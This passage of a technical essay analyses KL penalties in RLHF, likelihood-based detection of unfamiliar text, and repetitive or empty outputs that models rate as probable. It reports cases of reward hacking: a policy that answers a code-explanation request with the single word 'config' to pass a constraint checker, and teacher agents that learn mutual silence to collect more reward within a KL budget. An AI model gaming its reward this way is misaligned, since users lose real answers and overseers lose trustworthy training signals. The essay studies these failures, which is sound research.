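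Their alternative uses embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent text internally. They averaged the embeddings of an output's tokens and measured the average's distance from a normal distribution fitted to the training data. They then subtracted its distance from a second normal distribution, fitted to the model's outputs on a broad collection of web text, to get the relative Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the AUROC of both scores.

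| Task | Unfamiliar data | Perplexity | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Summarization | Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Summarization | Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Summarization | Casual dialogues (SAMSum) | 0.851 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Information technology | 0.343 | 0.951 |
| Translation | Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.959 |
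| Translation | Medical | 0.363 | 0.845 |
| Translation | Koran | 0.657 | 0.939 |
| Translation | Law | 0.392 | 0.355 |

Neither score identified the legal texts as a new domain, but this may not matter much for deciding whether to trust the output. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them better than it translated held-out sentences from its own domain.

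The summarization result has held up better than the translation result. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) repeated most of the tests, and perplexity again scored below chance on CNN and Daily Mail, with an AUROC of 0.417. On translation, its average AUROC was 0.72, about as good as most embedding methods, and it reached 0.91 on both information technology and subtitles. They trained their translation model for 100,000 steps, compared with two million in the original study, but they do not say whether this accounts for the difference. They attribute the gap between the two tasks to the number of acceptable outputs. High perplexity usually indicates a problem in translation, because a source sentence allows few good translations, but it can occur in summarization when nothing is wrong, because an article allows many good summaries.

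Much of the contrast with Arora and colleagues is probably because they scored text written by people. A model generates text to which it assigns high probability, so its outputs can have low perplexity even when they are useless. Ren and colleagues found that a common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". They do not report its perplexity, but a stock phrase like this could have low perplexity.

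Perplexity also became less informative about quality. Its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.256 on the BBC articles to 0.068 on the casual dialogues, where a positive value means that lower perplexity predicts better summaries. This is a problem for any scheme that uses likelihood to decide where to trust a model, because the signal weakened on the data where users needed it most.

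Distance scores based on embeddings can also fail. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, measured how far tweets lay from a set of ordinary tweets in the internal features of a small language model. Hateful tweets tended to lie closer to the set than other ordinary tweets did (AUROC 0.444), although a classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.644. The hateful tweets were centered farther away but clustered more tightly, and the tighter clustering had the larger effect. A distance score can rate a narrow group as typical for much the same reason that a density model can assign it high probability.

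### Dividing by a second model's likelihood

Part of a text's surprisal is unrelated to whether the text is familiar. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, reports an average log-likelihood of −2.08 for human web writing, −2.44 for human academic writing, and about −1.90 for machine-written text. The gap between the two kinds of human writing is therefore about twice that between human web writing and machine-written text.

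A likelihood ratio can remove this baseline. Jie Ren and others proposed the idea for images and other data in 2019, and Zhang and Wischik set out the reasoning. Suppose the probability of an item x is the product of a part for its content, x_S, and a part for its background, x_B. If a second model q gives the background about the same probability as the first model p does, then

p(x) / q(x) = p(x_S) p(x_B) / (q(x_S) q(x_B)) ≈ p(x_S) / q(x_S)

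and the background cancels. For text, suppose a 100-token contract has a surprisal of 300 nats under a general language model and 250 under a copy fine-tuned on legal documents. A casual email of the same length has 200 nats under the general model and 210 under the legal one. Judged by the legal model alone, the contract looks less familiar than the email. The log of the general model's probability divided by the legal model's is −50 for the contract and +10 for the email, which correctly marks the email as the foreign text.

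*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) demonstrates the cancellation in the detection of machine-written text, where low perplexity is treated as a sign of machine authorship and formal human prose causes false alarms. Dividing by the likelihood under a GPT-2 model tuned on human writing raised the AUROC against New York Times text from 0.838 to 0.992, but made the detector somewhat worse at detecting text from different generators.

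Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, applied the ratio to large language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on familiar text and scored new text by

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_finetuned(x)

where a high score marks the text as unfamiliar. Many developers already have both models, so the detector needs no further training. These are some of the results with the Llama model of 7 billion parameters:

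| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Movie-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | Requests of two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Ordinary email (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score of 0.008 to length. The newsgroup posts are much longer than the movie-review sentences, and longer texts have lower total likelihoods, so averaging over tokens would have removed some of the problem. Length may also have helped the ratio reach 1.000, because a long familiar text gives the fine-tuned model more tokens on which to beat the base model. Differences in length can inflate a detector's score considerably. When Saghir compared spam only with ordinary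 messages of similar length, the AUROC of one embedding-based score fell from 0.919 to 0.530. The results on short requests and Enron email are probably better evidence for the ratio.

The text messages are the exception, because the ratio depends on how well the base model represents the text. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, so a base model trained on ordinary language represents their messages poorly. Replacing it with one fine-tuned on spam raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 1.000.

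### A stated alternative

Zhang and Wischik anticipated this dependence. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio of an item's probabilities under two distributions is the best test of which one it came from, meaning that no other test misses fewer items at the same rate of false alarms. They conclude that the likelihood ratio is a principled method rather than a workaround for the failures of density.

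The lemma guarantees the best test against the distribution that produced the unfamiliar items, which is usually unknown. Detectors therefore use a proxy, such as Bishop's constant density, a base language model, a file compressor or a model of local pixel patterns. A ratio that is optimal against one proxy can do badly on items from another source, as it did with the misspelled spam. Zhang and Wischik leave open which proxies work across many kinds of unfamiliar data. They accept plain density for the different task of finding outliers, which only requires judging whether an item would be improbable under the training distribution.

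### The policy in the numerator

The KL penalty averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which is the log of a likelihood ratio. In this respect, it resembles the likelihood-ratio remedy more than the perplexity detector that failed. A technical term with a surprisal of 12 nats under both models adds nothing to the log-ratio, so the KL term does not penalize academic prose merely for being hard to predict.

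The penalty doesn't need a proxy either, because its alternative distribution is the policy, whose probabilities the training code can compute. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the log-ratio is the best score for deciding whether an output came from the policy or the reference model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's outputs, so it measures how strong the evidence for the policy is, on average, when the output did come from it.

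But we can know which model wrote an output without knowing whether the reward model can judge it. The log-ratio starts at zero for every string, including gibberish, and changes only as the policy changes. It therefore measures how much a string's probability has changed from the reference model to the policy, which can differ from the string's distance to human text or to the reward model's training data. If Stiennon and colleagues' policy had learned to write more like the people whose summaries helped train their reward model, it would have been penalized for moving toward the reward model's training data.

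The penalty also contains no term for the probability of the prompt. Suppose a summarizer of BBC articles is trained further by RLHF, with the original model as the reference, and the prompts now include CNN articles. If both models summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted" 90% of the time, that output has a log-ratio of zero. An unfamiliar prompt doesn't raise the penalty unless the policy changes what it writes in response, even if the reward model's training data contained nothing similar.

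Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing the KL log-ratio as a detector of unfamiliar prompts. They let fine-tuned models answer questions, then divided the base model's probability for each answer, given the question, by the fine-tuned model's. The negative log of that ratio is the log-ratio in a KL penalty with the fine-tuned model as the policy and the base model as the reference. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions outside each model's specialty from questions within it, when a high ratio of base to fine-tuned probability counts as unfamiliar.

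| Fine-tuned model | Reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD) | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Physical common sense (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Law | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

The mathematics model's answers tended to have smaller KL log-ratios on unfamiliar questions, while the law model's tended to have larger ones, almost without exception on PIQA. The size of the log-ratio therefore did not consistently indicate whether a question was familiar. A score that used the probability of the answer without the question stayed above 0.6 on all six pairs, but the KL penalty always conditions on the prompt. The experiment is only indirect evidence about RLHF, because it involved no reward model and defined familiarity as closeness to the fine-tuning data rather than to the reference model's training data.

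### Confident errors at near-zero perplexity

A larger or better-trained reference model may not solve these problems. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that for one simple task, copying a string of zeros and ones, confidence itself creates errors that perplexity does not reveal. The proof covers decoder-only Transformers, the architecture of most language models, provided that the way they encode token positions meets a condition that most common methods satisfy. It also assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token and that its probabilities never fall below some small floor.

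Suppose such a model correctly copies every opening stretch of some infinite string, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length, there is another string of that length that the model fails to copy, and

log-perplexity of the correct copy < −log(1 − γ) + ε.

If the model is certain of the first string (γ = 0), its log-perplexity on the strings it gets wrong approaches zero as those strings grow longer.

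The proof relies on a continuity property of these Transformers. Flipping one bit of a long enough input barely changes the model's output probabilities, so the model reproduces the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That bit has a high surprisal, but perplexity averages it with all the others. If the correct bit has a probability of one in a million, its surprisal is 13.8 nats, which adds only 0.0138 nats to the average over 1,000 bits.

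Veličković and colleagues checked the prediction on a small Transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, their log-perplexities converged while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The Gemma results were noisy because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early. The theorem covers only copying, and it proves that such strings exist but not that they are common. With random sampling, the result also requires the chance of an accidental error to stay small over the whole string.

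The KL penalty sums the log-ratios of an output's tokens, so the averaging problem does not carry over directly. A single change of 13.8 nats adds 13.8 nats to the sum whether the answer is short or long. A developer who monitored only the divergence per token would still face the problem, because over 1,000 tokens the same change would average about 0.014 nats per token, which is negligible beside the 0.25 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

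When the reference model is confidently wrong, the KL penalty discourages the policy from correcting the error. A policy that repeats the error has a log-ratio of about zero, while one that always copies the string correctly incurs the full 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the correct copy as often as the wrong one only if the reward model scores the correct copy about 1.4 units higher.

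## Repetitive text that a language model rates as probable

The most probable output of a language model is often useless. In translation it is frequently an empty string, and in longer text it tends to be a loop that repeats one sentence. A likelihood threshold would classify both as very familiar. The KL penalty discourages a policy from producing them more often than the reference model does, but the penalty can be small enough for an error in the reward to outweigh it.

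### Empty translations

Translation systems usually look for a probable output with beam search, which extends a few partial translations one token at a time and drops the rest, so it can miss the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds it. Each additional token lowers a translation's probability, so their search can discard a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the best complete one found so far.

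They ran the search on an English–German test set of 2,169 sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty one, in which the model ends its output before writing a word. This was true of almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Exact search therefore scored only 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3. A larger and better model still rated the empty translation most probable for 25.8% of sentences.

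When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out very short translations, the search still often returned translations only 30% to 50% as long as the source. Dividing the log-probability by the length corrected this, but the slower search still scored slightly below ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0) on the sentences where they could run it. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists the ten most probable translations of one sentence, with the empty translation first and the best translation tenth.

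Like the run of 100 heads, the empty translation can be the most probable output and still be rare among samples. When it is the most probable, a policy that always returned it would incur a KL penalty for its full surprisal, but a smaller one than a policy that always returned any other output. This also matters for an agent that can choose to stay silent.

### Loops in open-ended text

Exact search is impractical for long passages, but simpler methods have a related problem. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web documents and compared several ways of choosing each next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and pure sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Lowering the temperature below 1 shifts probability toward tokens that are already likely. Nucleus sampling,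 which they introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.95.

They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and counted a passage as a loop if it ended in at least three copies of the same phrase. The surprisal figures in the table are the logarithms of the perplexities they reported.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Surprisal per token (nats) | Passages ending in a loop |
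|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 1.25 | 8.86% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 2.33 | 0.66% |
| Nucleus sampling (0.95) | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.22% |

Text from greedy decoding has about a sixth of the surprisal of human text, so a likelihood threshold would rate it as far more familiar. A two-sided typicality test would probably flag it, because its surprisal is far below the model's entropy. That entropy is about 3.12 nats per token here, estimated from the average surprisal of the model's own samples. Wider beams produced fewer loops mostly because their outputs were shorter. When it kept 64 or more partial texts, beam search tended to stop right after the prompt, much as exact search does in translation.

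Pure sampling is the most relevant method for the KL penalty, because a policy that equals the reference model generates text this way during training. It produced loops in only 0.22% of passages, slightly less often than people did. Each loop is probable compared with other strings of its length, but all the loops together have little total probability. However, Holtzman and colleagues found that pure sampling's output was often incoherent. The KL penalty would not penalize a policy for reproducing that incoherence at the reference model's rate.

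Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that human text will never be the most probable text, because people avoid stating the obvious. So they thought larger models trained the same way were unlikely to solve the problem. They also noticed that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated, whether it came from human text or from random sampling.

### Each copy raises the probability of the next

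Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter Transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They took a sentence, repeated it up to 100 times, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each token in each copy. With "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

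The experiment used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, each repeated multiple times. In all three groups, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability in the second copy than in the first. The average probability then rose with nearly every further copy until it levelled off, and most of the increase came in the first few copies. Sentences that started out more probable rose faster and levelled off at a higher probability, while random strings gained less.

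In Wikitext-103, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the sentence before them, so the model's loops do not simply reflect how often people repeat themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest that when the current words match earlier ones, the model has learned to copy whatever came next. This explains why greedy decoding gets stuck. It chooses probable sentences, which reinforce themselves most strongly when repeated, and each copy makes the model less likely to stop repeating.

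They also developed a training method, DITTO, to reduce repetition. It adds artificial passages made of one repeated sentence and trains the model to give each token a fixed fraction of the probability it had in the previous copy. With a fraction of one half, the share of duplicate sentences under greedy decoding fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, and perplexity on ordinary text improved slightly, from 25.68 to 24.33. Training can therefore at least partly correct the high probability a model gives to loops, and a developer could apply it to the reference model before RLHF.

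### Larger and newer models

The feedback is stronger in larger models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion. After ten copies of a sentence, the probability of another copy had risen sharply in every model. When the repeated sentence was "Answer is A", the smallest LLaMA model's probability for "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Even strings of random tokens reached probabilities near 1, unlike in the 2022 experiments. Yan and colleagues think the difference may come from larger models and much more training data.

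They found that the effect does not require repeating whole sentences. In one experiment, they kept two tokens of a random string fixed and replaced the others with new random tokens in each copy. If the two fixed tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second after the first rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several copies. If other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference.

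Yan and colleagues attribute the effect to ordinary training. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared, the more likely it is to appear next, and a model that predicts text well has to learn this. Copying also helps when a prompt contains several solved multiple-choice questions, because the repeated labels help the model answer with one of the letters A to D. Replacing the repeated labels weakened this effect, but replacing the text of the example questions and options did not. A developer who removed all copying from a reference model would therefore also remove this benefit.

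In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They cut each of 16,000 human sentences off after 50 characters and let the model continue with greedy decoding. It fell into a cycle in 82% of cases. They compared these natural loops with loops they induced by showing the model the same sequence twice. In both cases, the probability of the next token rose from one cycle to the next and the entropy fell, but the natural loops had high probabilities from the start, while the induced ones began with low probabilities and caught up. The two kinds of loop also relied on partly different attention heads, the components that let a Transformer use earlier tokens.

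OPT, LLaMA and Pythia are base models, trained only to predict text. The reference model in RLHF has usually been trained further on instructions or conversations, which could change the probability it assigns to loops. These experiments are good evidence that scale alone does not remove the feedback, but weaker evidence about the exact probabilities a current reference model would assign.

### The cost of a loop

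The following numbers are invented, but they match the pattern that Xu and colleagues found. Suppose a policy writes a 10-token sentence 50 times, producing a 500-token output.

| Part of the output | Tokens | Reference surprisal per token (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Second copy | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Third copy | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Remaining 47 copies | 470 | 0.05 | 23.5 |
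| Whole output | 500 | | 66.5 |

If ordinary text has a surprisal of 2.5 nats per token, 500 tokens have a total surprisal of 1,250 nats. The loop is therefore about e^1,183 times as probable as a typical ordinary text of that length, and a likelihood detector would rate it as far more familiar.

The KL penalty also depends on the variety of the policy's outputs:

| Policy | Average surprisal (nats) | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
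|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, sampled from the reference model | 1,250 | 1,250 | 0 |
| One fixed ordinary text | 1,250 | 0 | 1,250 |
| First sentence sampled from the reference model, then copied | 66.5 | 30 | 36.5 |
| The same looped sentence every time | 66.5 | 0 | 66.5 |

If a policy samples its first sentence from the reference model, the log-ratio for those ten tokens is zero for every output. It becomes positive once the policy starts copying the sentence with certainty. The second copy adds 10 nats and the third adds 3, so the log-ratio per token is highest at the start of the loop. The remaining 470 tokens add only 0.05 nats each, but together they add 23.5 nats, nearly two thirds of the total. If their surprisal were 0.01 nats each instead, the total would be 17.7 nats, and most of it would come from the second and third copies.

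The policy could avoid the later penalty by copying only the second and third sentences and then using the reference model's probabilities. The penalty would be 13 nats for entering the loop and zero afterwards. But a surprisal of 0.05 nats means the reference model has about a 5% chance of leaving the loop at each token, so the repetition would continue for only about 20 more tokens on average.

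Spread over the output, 36.5 nats is 0.073 nats per token, less than a third of the 0.25 that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their tighter setting. (The measurements by Xu and colleagues cannot supply exact values for this calculation, because they averaged the probabilities of tokens rather than their surprisals. If nine tokens have a probability of 1 and a tenth has 0.01, the average probability is 0.90, but the sentence still has 4.6 nats of surprisal.)

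Some loops require less KL divergence than this one. In the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues, 0.22% of passages generated by pure sampling, or about 11 of 5,000, ended in a loop. By the bound on the KL divergence needed to move probability into a set, a policy that always ended in such a loop would have a KL divergence of at least log(1/0.0022), or 6.1 nats. If loops were about equally common for every prompt, the policy could come close to that minimum by reproducing the reference model's mixture of loops, including short phrases that start repeating only near the end. Over 200 tokens, 6.1 nats is only 0.03 nats per token.

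DITTO-style training could make loops far less probable under the reference model. Suppose the model halved each token's probability with every copy. The surprisal per token would start at 3 nats and rise by 0.69 nats with each copy, so 50 copies would total about 10,000 nats instead of 66.5. No trained model is likely to match this halving exactly, but even a partial change could remove the loop's likelihood advantage.

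### The objective without entropy

The entropy term makes a large difference to which policy is optimal. Without it, the RLHF objective becomes

E[r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

This is a weighted average in which each output has a fixed score and the policy's probabilities are the weights. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest score:

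y* = argmax_y [r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x)].

The policy is deterministic, unless several outputs tie for first place. If the reward is the same for every output, y* is the reference model's most probable string. For more than half of the sentences Stahlberg and Byrne tested, that string would be an empty translation.

Without the entropy term, and with outputs fixed at 500 tokens, an ordinary text would need a reward more than 1,183.5β higher than the invented loop's to win. At β = 0.1, that is about 118 standard deviations of the reward. With the entropy term restored, the loops need the higher reward, because the reference model gives them a total probability of e^−36.5. For the loops to make up half of the optimal policy's output, their reward must be higher by about 36.5β, or 3.65 standard deviations.

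A developer might instead keep the KL penalty and add a separate reward for likelihood, λ log π_ref. Collecting the terms and solving as before gives the optimal policy

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + λ/β) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The exponent sharpens the reference distribution by multiplying differences in surprisal, and the policy approaches the deterministic one as λ grows relative to β. Even a small λ can make loops common. If all ordinary texts were equally probable, there would be e^1,250 of them, against e^30 loops. Raising each probability to the power s would give the ordinary texts a total weight of e^(1,250 − 1,250s) and the loops a total weight of e^(30 − 66.5s). These are equal at s = 1.031, so a likelihood reward of about 3% of β would bring loops up to half the output. Real texts vary in surprisal, and sharpening also favors the more predictable ordinary texts, so the actual threshold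 could be well above 3%.

### A likelihood bonus in training

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried a reward of this kind. They trained models on requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The basic reward was the share of constraints that an output met, whether or not it answered the request. Policies exploited this. One policy was asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, and it answered with the single word "config", which passed the check.

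To protect the answers, Yoon and colleagues considered adding the reference model's likelihood to the reward. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output y given a request x and constraints c is the one that maximizes

log p(c|y, x) + log p(y|x).

The program's check replaces the first term, and a likelihood bonus serves as the second. The target here is the single most probable output under the posterior, not the whole posterior distribution as in Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of RLHF, so there is no entropy term.

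In the experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that had already learned to follow instructions. An output that met at least one constraint received a bonus of

0.1 × exp(average log-likelihood per token),

where the frozen reference model computed the log-likelihood from the request without its constraints. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average log-likelihood per token | Length (tokens) |
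|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| With the likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

The bonus raised the likelihood well above its starting value, but quality fell further than it had without the bonus. The outputs became long and repetitive: 17.7% of their adjacent token pairs were distinct, compared with 71.3% before training.

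Averaging per token probably explains much of the extra length. Total log-likelihood favors short outputs, as in translation, but an average improves whenever the next token is more predictable than the average so far. In the invented loop, the average surprisal falls from 1.43 nats per token after three copies to 0.13 after fifty. A policy that has found a loop can therefore raise its bonus by continuing it, and here the only limit was a maximum of 2,048 tokens.

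Yoon and colleagues list a KL penalty with β = 0.001 in the settings for all their models, so the repetition developed despite the penalty, which was probably too weak to matter. For the invented loop, the bonus would be about 0.088, compared with 0.008 for ordinary text, while a KL divergence of 36.5 nats would incur a penalty of 0.037. This comparison is rough because their training algorithm rescales rewards among outputs for the same prompt and applies the KL penalty separately.

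In training with the constraint reward alone, raising the KL penalty's weight β to 0.05 restored quality to 3.98, but the policy then met only 23.00% of constraints, hardly more than before training. No run combined the stronger penalty with the likelihood bonus, so the experiment does not show how large β would have to be to prevent the loops.

They limited the likelihood on both sides. Before training, the reference model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers, both calculated given the request alone, set a lower and an upper bound. An output between the bounds gets a fixed bonus if it meets at least one constraint, and an output above the upper bound gets no reward. With both bounds, the policy met 28.78% of constraints with a quality of 4.01. Without the upper bound, quality fell to 3.51 and the average length rose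 to 780 tokens. As in a typicality test, an unusually high likelihood counts against an output. The evidence comes from one small model, though, and relies on another language model's ratings.

### When the reward allows loops

A likelihood reward does not always lead to repetition. Jaques and colleagues compared a likelihood-only reward with two forms of KL control on melodies. In the original network's output, 63.3% of notes belonged to excessively repeated segments. After training, the figure was 0.0% with the likelihood-only reward, and 0.02% and 0.03% with the two forms of KL control.

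The task reward explains why entropy made little difference here. It subtracted 100 for each excessively repeated note, which was equivalent to 200 nats of log-probability at the weighting Jaques and colleagues used. Choosing among all 38 possible actions at random has a surprisal of only 3.6 nats per note, so no gain in likelihood could compensate for the penalty. One of the KL methods still produced melodies with runs of repeated notes, which they attributed to the original network's strong tendency to repeat.

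In their molecule experiment, the reward itself favored repetition, because long carbon chains scored unrealistically well on a measure of how a molecule divides between oil and water. They penalized any chain longer than the longest in the training data, which was in effect a hand-built novelty detector for the one kind of repetition they had noticed.

If all loops have one reward and all other outputs have another, the odds formula for the degenerate string D also applies to loops as a group under the optimal policy with a KL penalty. When the two rewards are equal, loops are as common as they are under the reference model, so the penalty does not remove them. If the reference model produces loops 0.22% of the time, as Holtzman and colleagues measured, and β = 0.1, loops make up half the output when their reward is 0.61 higher than that of other outputs, and about 0.0015% when it is 0.5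 lower.

Ordinary outputs usually differ in reward. Suppose half score 0 and half score 1, again with β = 0.1. Loops that score 0.5 match the average output, but they become about 74 times rarer under the optimal policy, because training shifts probability toward the texts that score 1. Loops become more common only if they score above 0.93. Under a KL penalty, then, loops increase only when their reward is close to or above that of the best alternatives, and they persist when the reward does not distinguish them from other text.

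The decoding method can also cause loops that the penalty did not detect. Training code computes the log-ratio on text sampled from the policy, but users may run the finished model with greedy decoding or a low temperature. A policy identical to GPT-2 Large would have zero KL divergence from it, yet with greedy decoding it would still loop on 74% of the prompts that Holtzman and colleagues used.

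## An agent that learned to stay silent within its KL budget

A conversational agent can end its turn without writing anything, just as a translation system can return an empty translation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) trained agents that learned to do this because it raised their reward. Each agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, which capped its total divergence from the reference model over a whole conversation. The paper also proves a theorem about idealized reference models, which suggests that training the reference model on more data would not solve the problem.

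### The teacher and the student

The agent played a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies and also served as the agent's reference model. After each reply, a small classifier, DistilBERT, scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1. The agent's reward was the sum of these scores, and the episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

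Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty with a fixed β but struggled to find a value that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter. If they raised β enough to prevent this, the agent never started learning. The formula for the optimal policy implies something similar, since an output goes from rare to dominant as its extra reward grows by a few multiples of β.

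They therefore built the limit into the agent. Mixtral's own weights stayed fixed, and a single trainable layer read its internal activations and proposed changes to its next-token probabilities. The layer also chose how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. The code then sampled from a mixture,

π = a × (changed distribution) + (1 − a) × π_ref

with a chosen so that the divergence for that token matched the amount the layer had picked. After each token, the code subtracted the token's log-ratio from the budget.

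The nearest common practice is to adjust β until the divergence reaches a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did for some tasks. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives their rule:

β ← β(1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

β rises by up to 2% per update if the measured divergence is too high and falls if it is too low. Adjusting β controls the average divergence over many outputs, whereas the mixture limits the divergence within each episode. Unlike a penalty, a budget lets the agent diverge without being penalized until the budget runs out, so the agent has no reason to leave any of it unused if using more would raise the reward.

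### Mutual silence

The classifier scored an empty student reply as neutral, at 0.5, which is lower than a cheerful reply scores. But an empty reply uses very few tokens, so more exchanges fit in a transcript. Suppose, for illustration, that a silent exchange takes 8 tokens and an ordinary one takes 40. A 256-token transcript then fits either 32 silent exchanges, which score 16 in total, or 6 ordinary ones, which score at most 6.

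The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing, and the student soon said nothing either. They used much of their budget on the first few replies, after which staying silent added very little KL, presumably because each silent exchange makes the next more likely, much as repeated sentences do. They also switched from double to single line spacing, which let them fit in more replies and added to the KL basically only once. The agents with 10 nats did not have enough budget to change the spacing and could not reliably get empty replies from the student. They still used almost all of their budget trying to establish the silence, with moderate success.

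The student's replies probably made it easier for the agent to stay silent. Cohen and colleagues generated them at a temperature of 0.05, which is close to greedy decoding and therefore prone to repetition. More varied replies might have prompted the agent to speak more often.

To compare the agents, GPT-3.5 judged pairs of transcripts. The table gives the winner in each comparison and how often it won.

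| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model against 20-nat agent | Reference model, 88.7% | Reference model, 96.0% |
| Reference model against 10-nat agent | Reference model, 84.7% | Reference model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 5 percentage points either way, so sampling error is unlikely to explain these results. Halving the budget improved the transcripts, but they were still much worse than the untrained model's.

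The evidence is limited to one task, with a crude reward that favored silence, and to two models, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, that are several generations behind current ones. Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the four because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore describe only agents that optimized the reward successfully.

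### Total divergence and divergence per token

A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens is 0.08 nats per token, about a third of the tighter rate that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. By that measure the agents stayed close to the reference model, though the 256 tokens include the student's, which don't count against the budget.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The share of the teacher's replies that were empty stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, though one might expect the longer conversations to look more ordinary.

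Tokens can contribute very unequally to the total KL divergence. Suppose an agent uses 8 nats in the first 30 tokens to establish a pattern, then 0.004 nats per token to maintain it.

| Length of episode | Total divergence (nats) | Divergence per token (nats) | Share of episode after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 8.9 | 0.035 | 88% |
| 512 tokens | 9.9 | 0.019 | 94% |

The divergence per token falls by almost half in the longer episode, even though more of the text follows the new pattern. The per-token average mostly measures how long the agent continued after switching to that pattern.

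Unlike a cap per token, a cap on total KL divergence also sets a limit that holds however long the episodes are. Under a 10-nat budget, the bound for sets of outputs implies that training cannot make a behavior certain if the reference model shows it in fewer than about one in 22,000 episodes (e^10 is about 22,000). Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

However, a fixed total KL budget can rule out a harmless change in a long conversation while still allowing a single switch to silence. For example, if a consistently plainer vocabulary adds 0.05 nats per token, it uses 12.8 nats over 256 tokens and 25.6 over 512.

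### Close to the model, far from people

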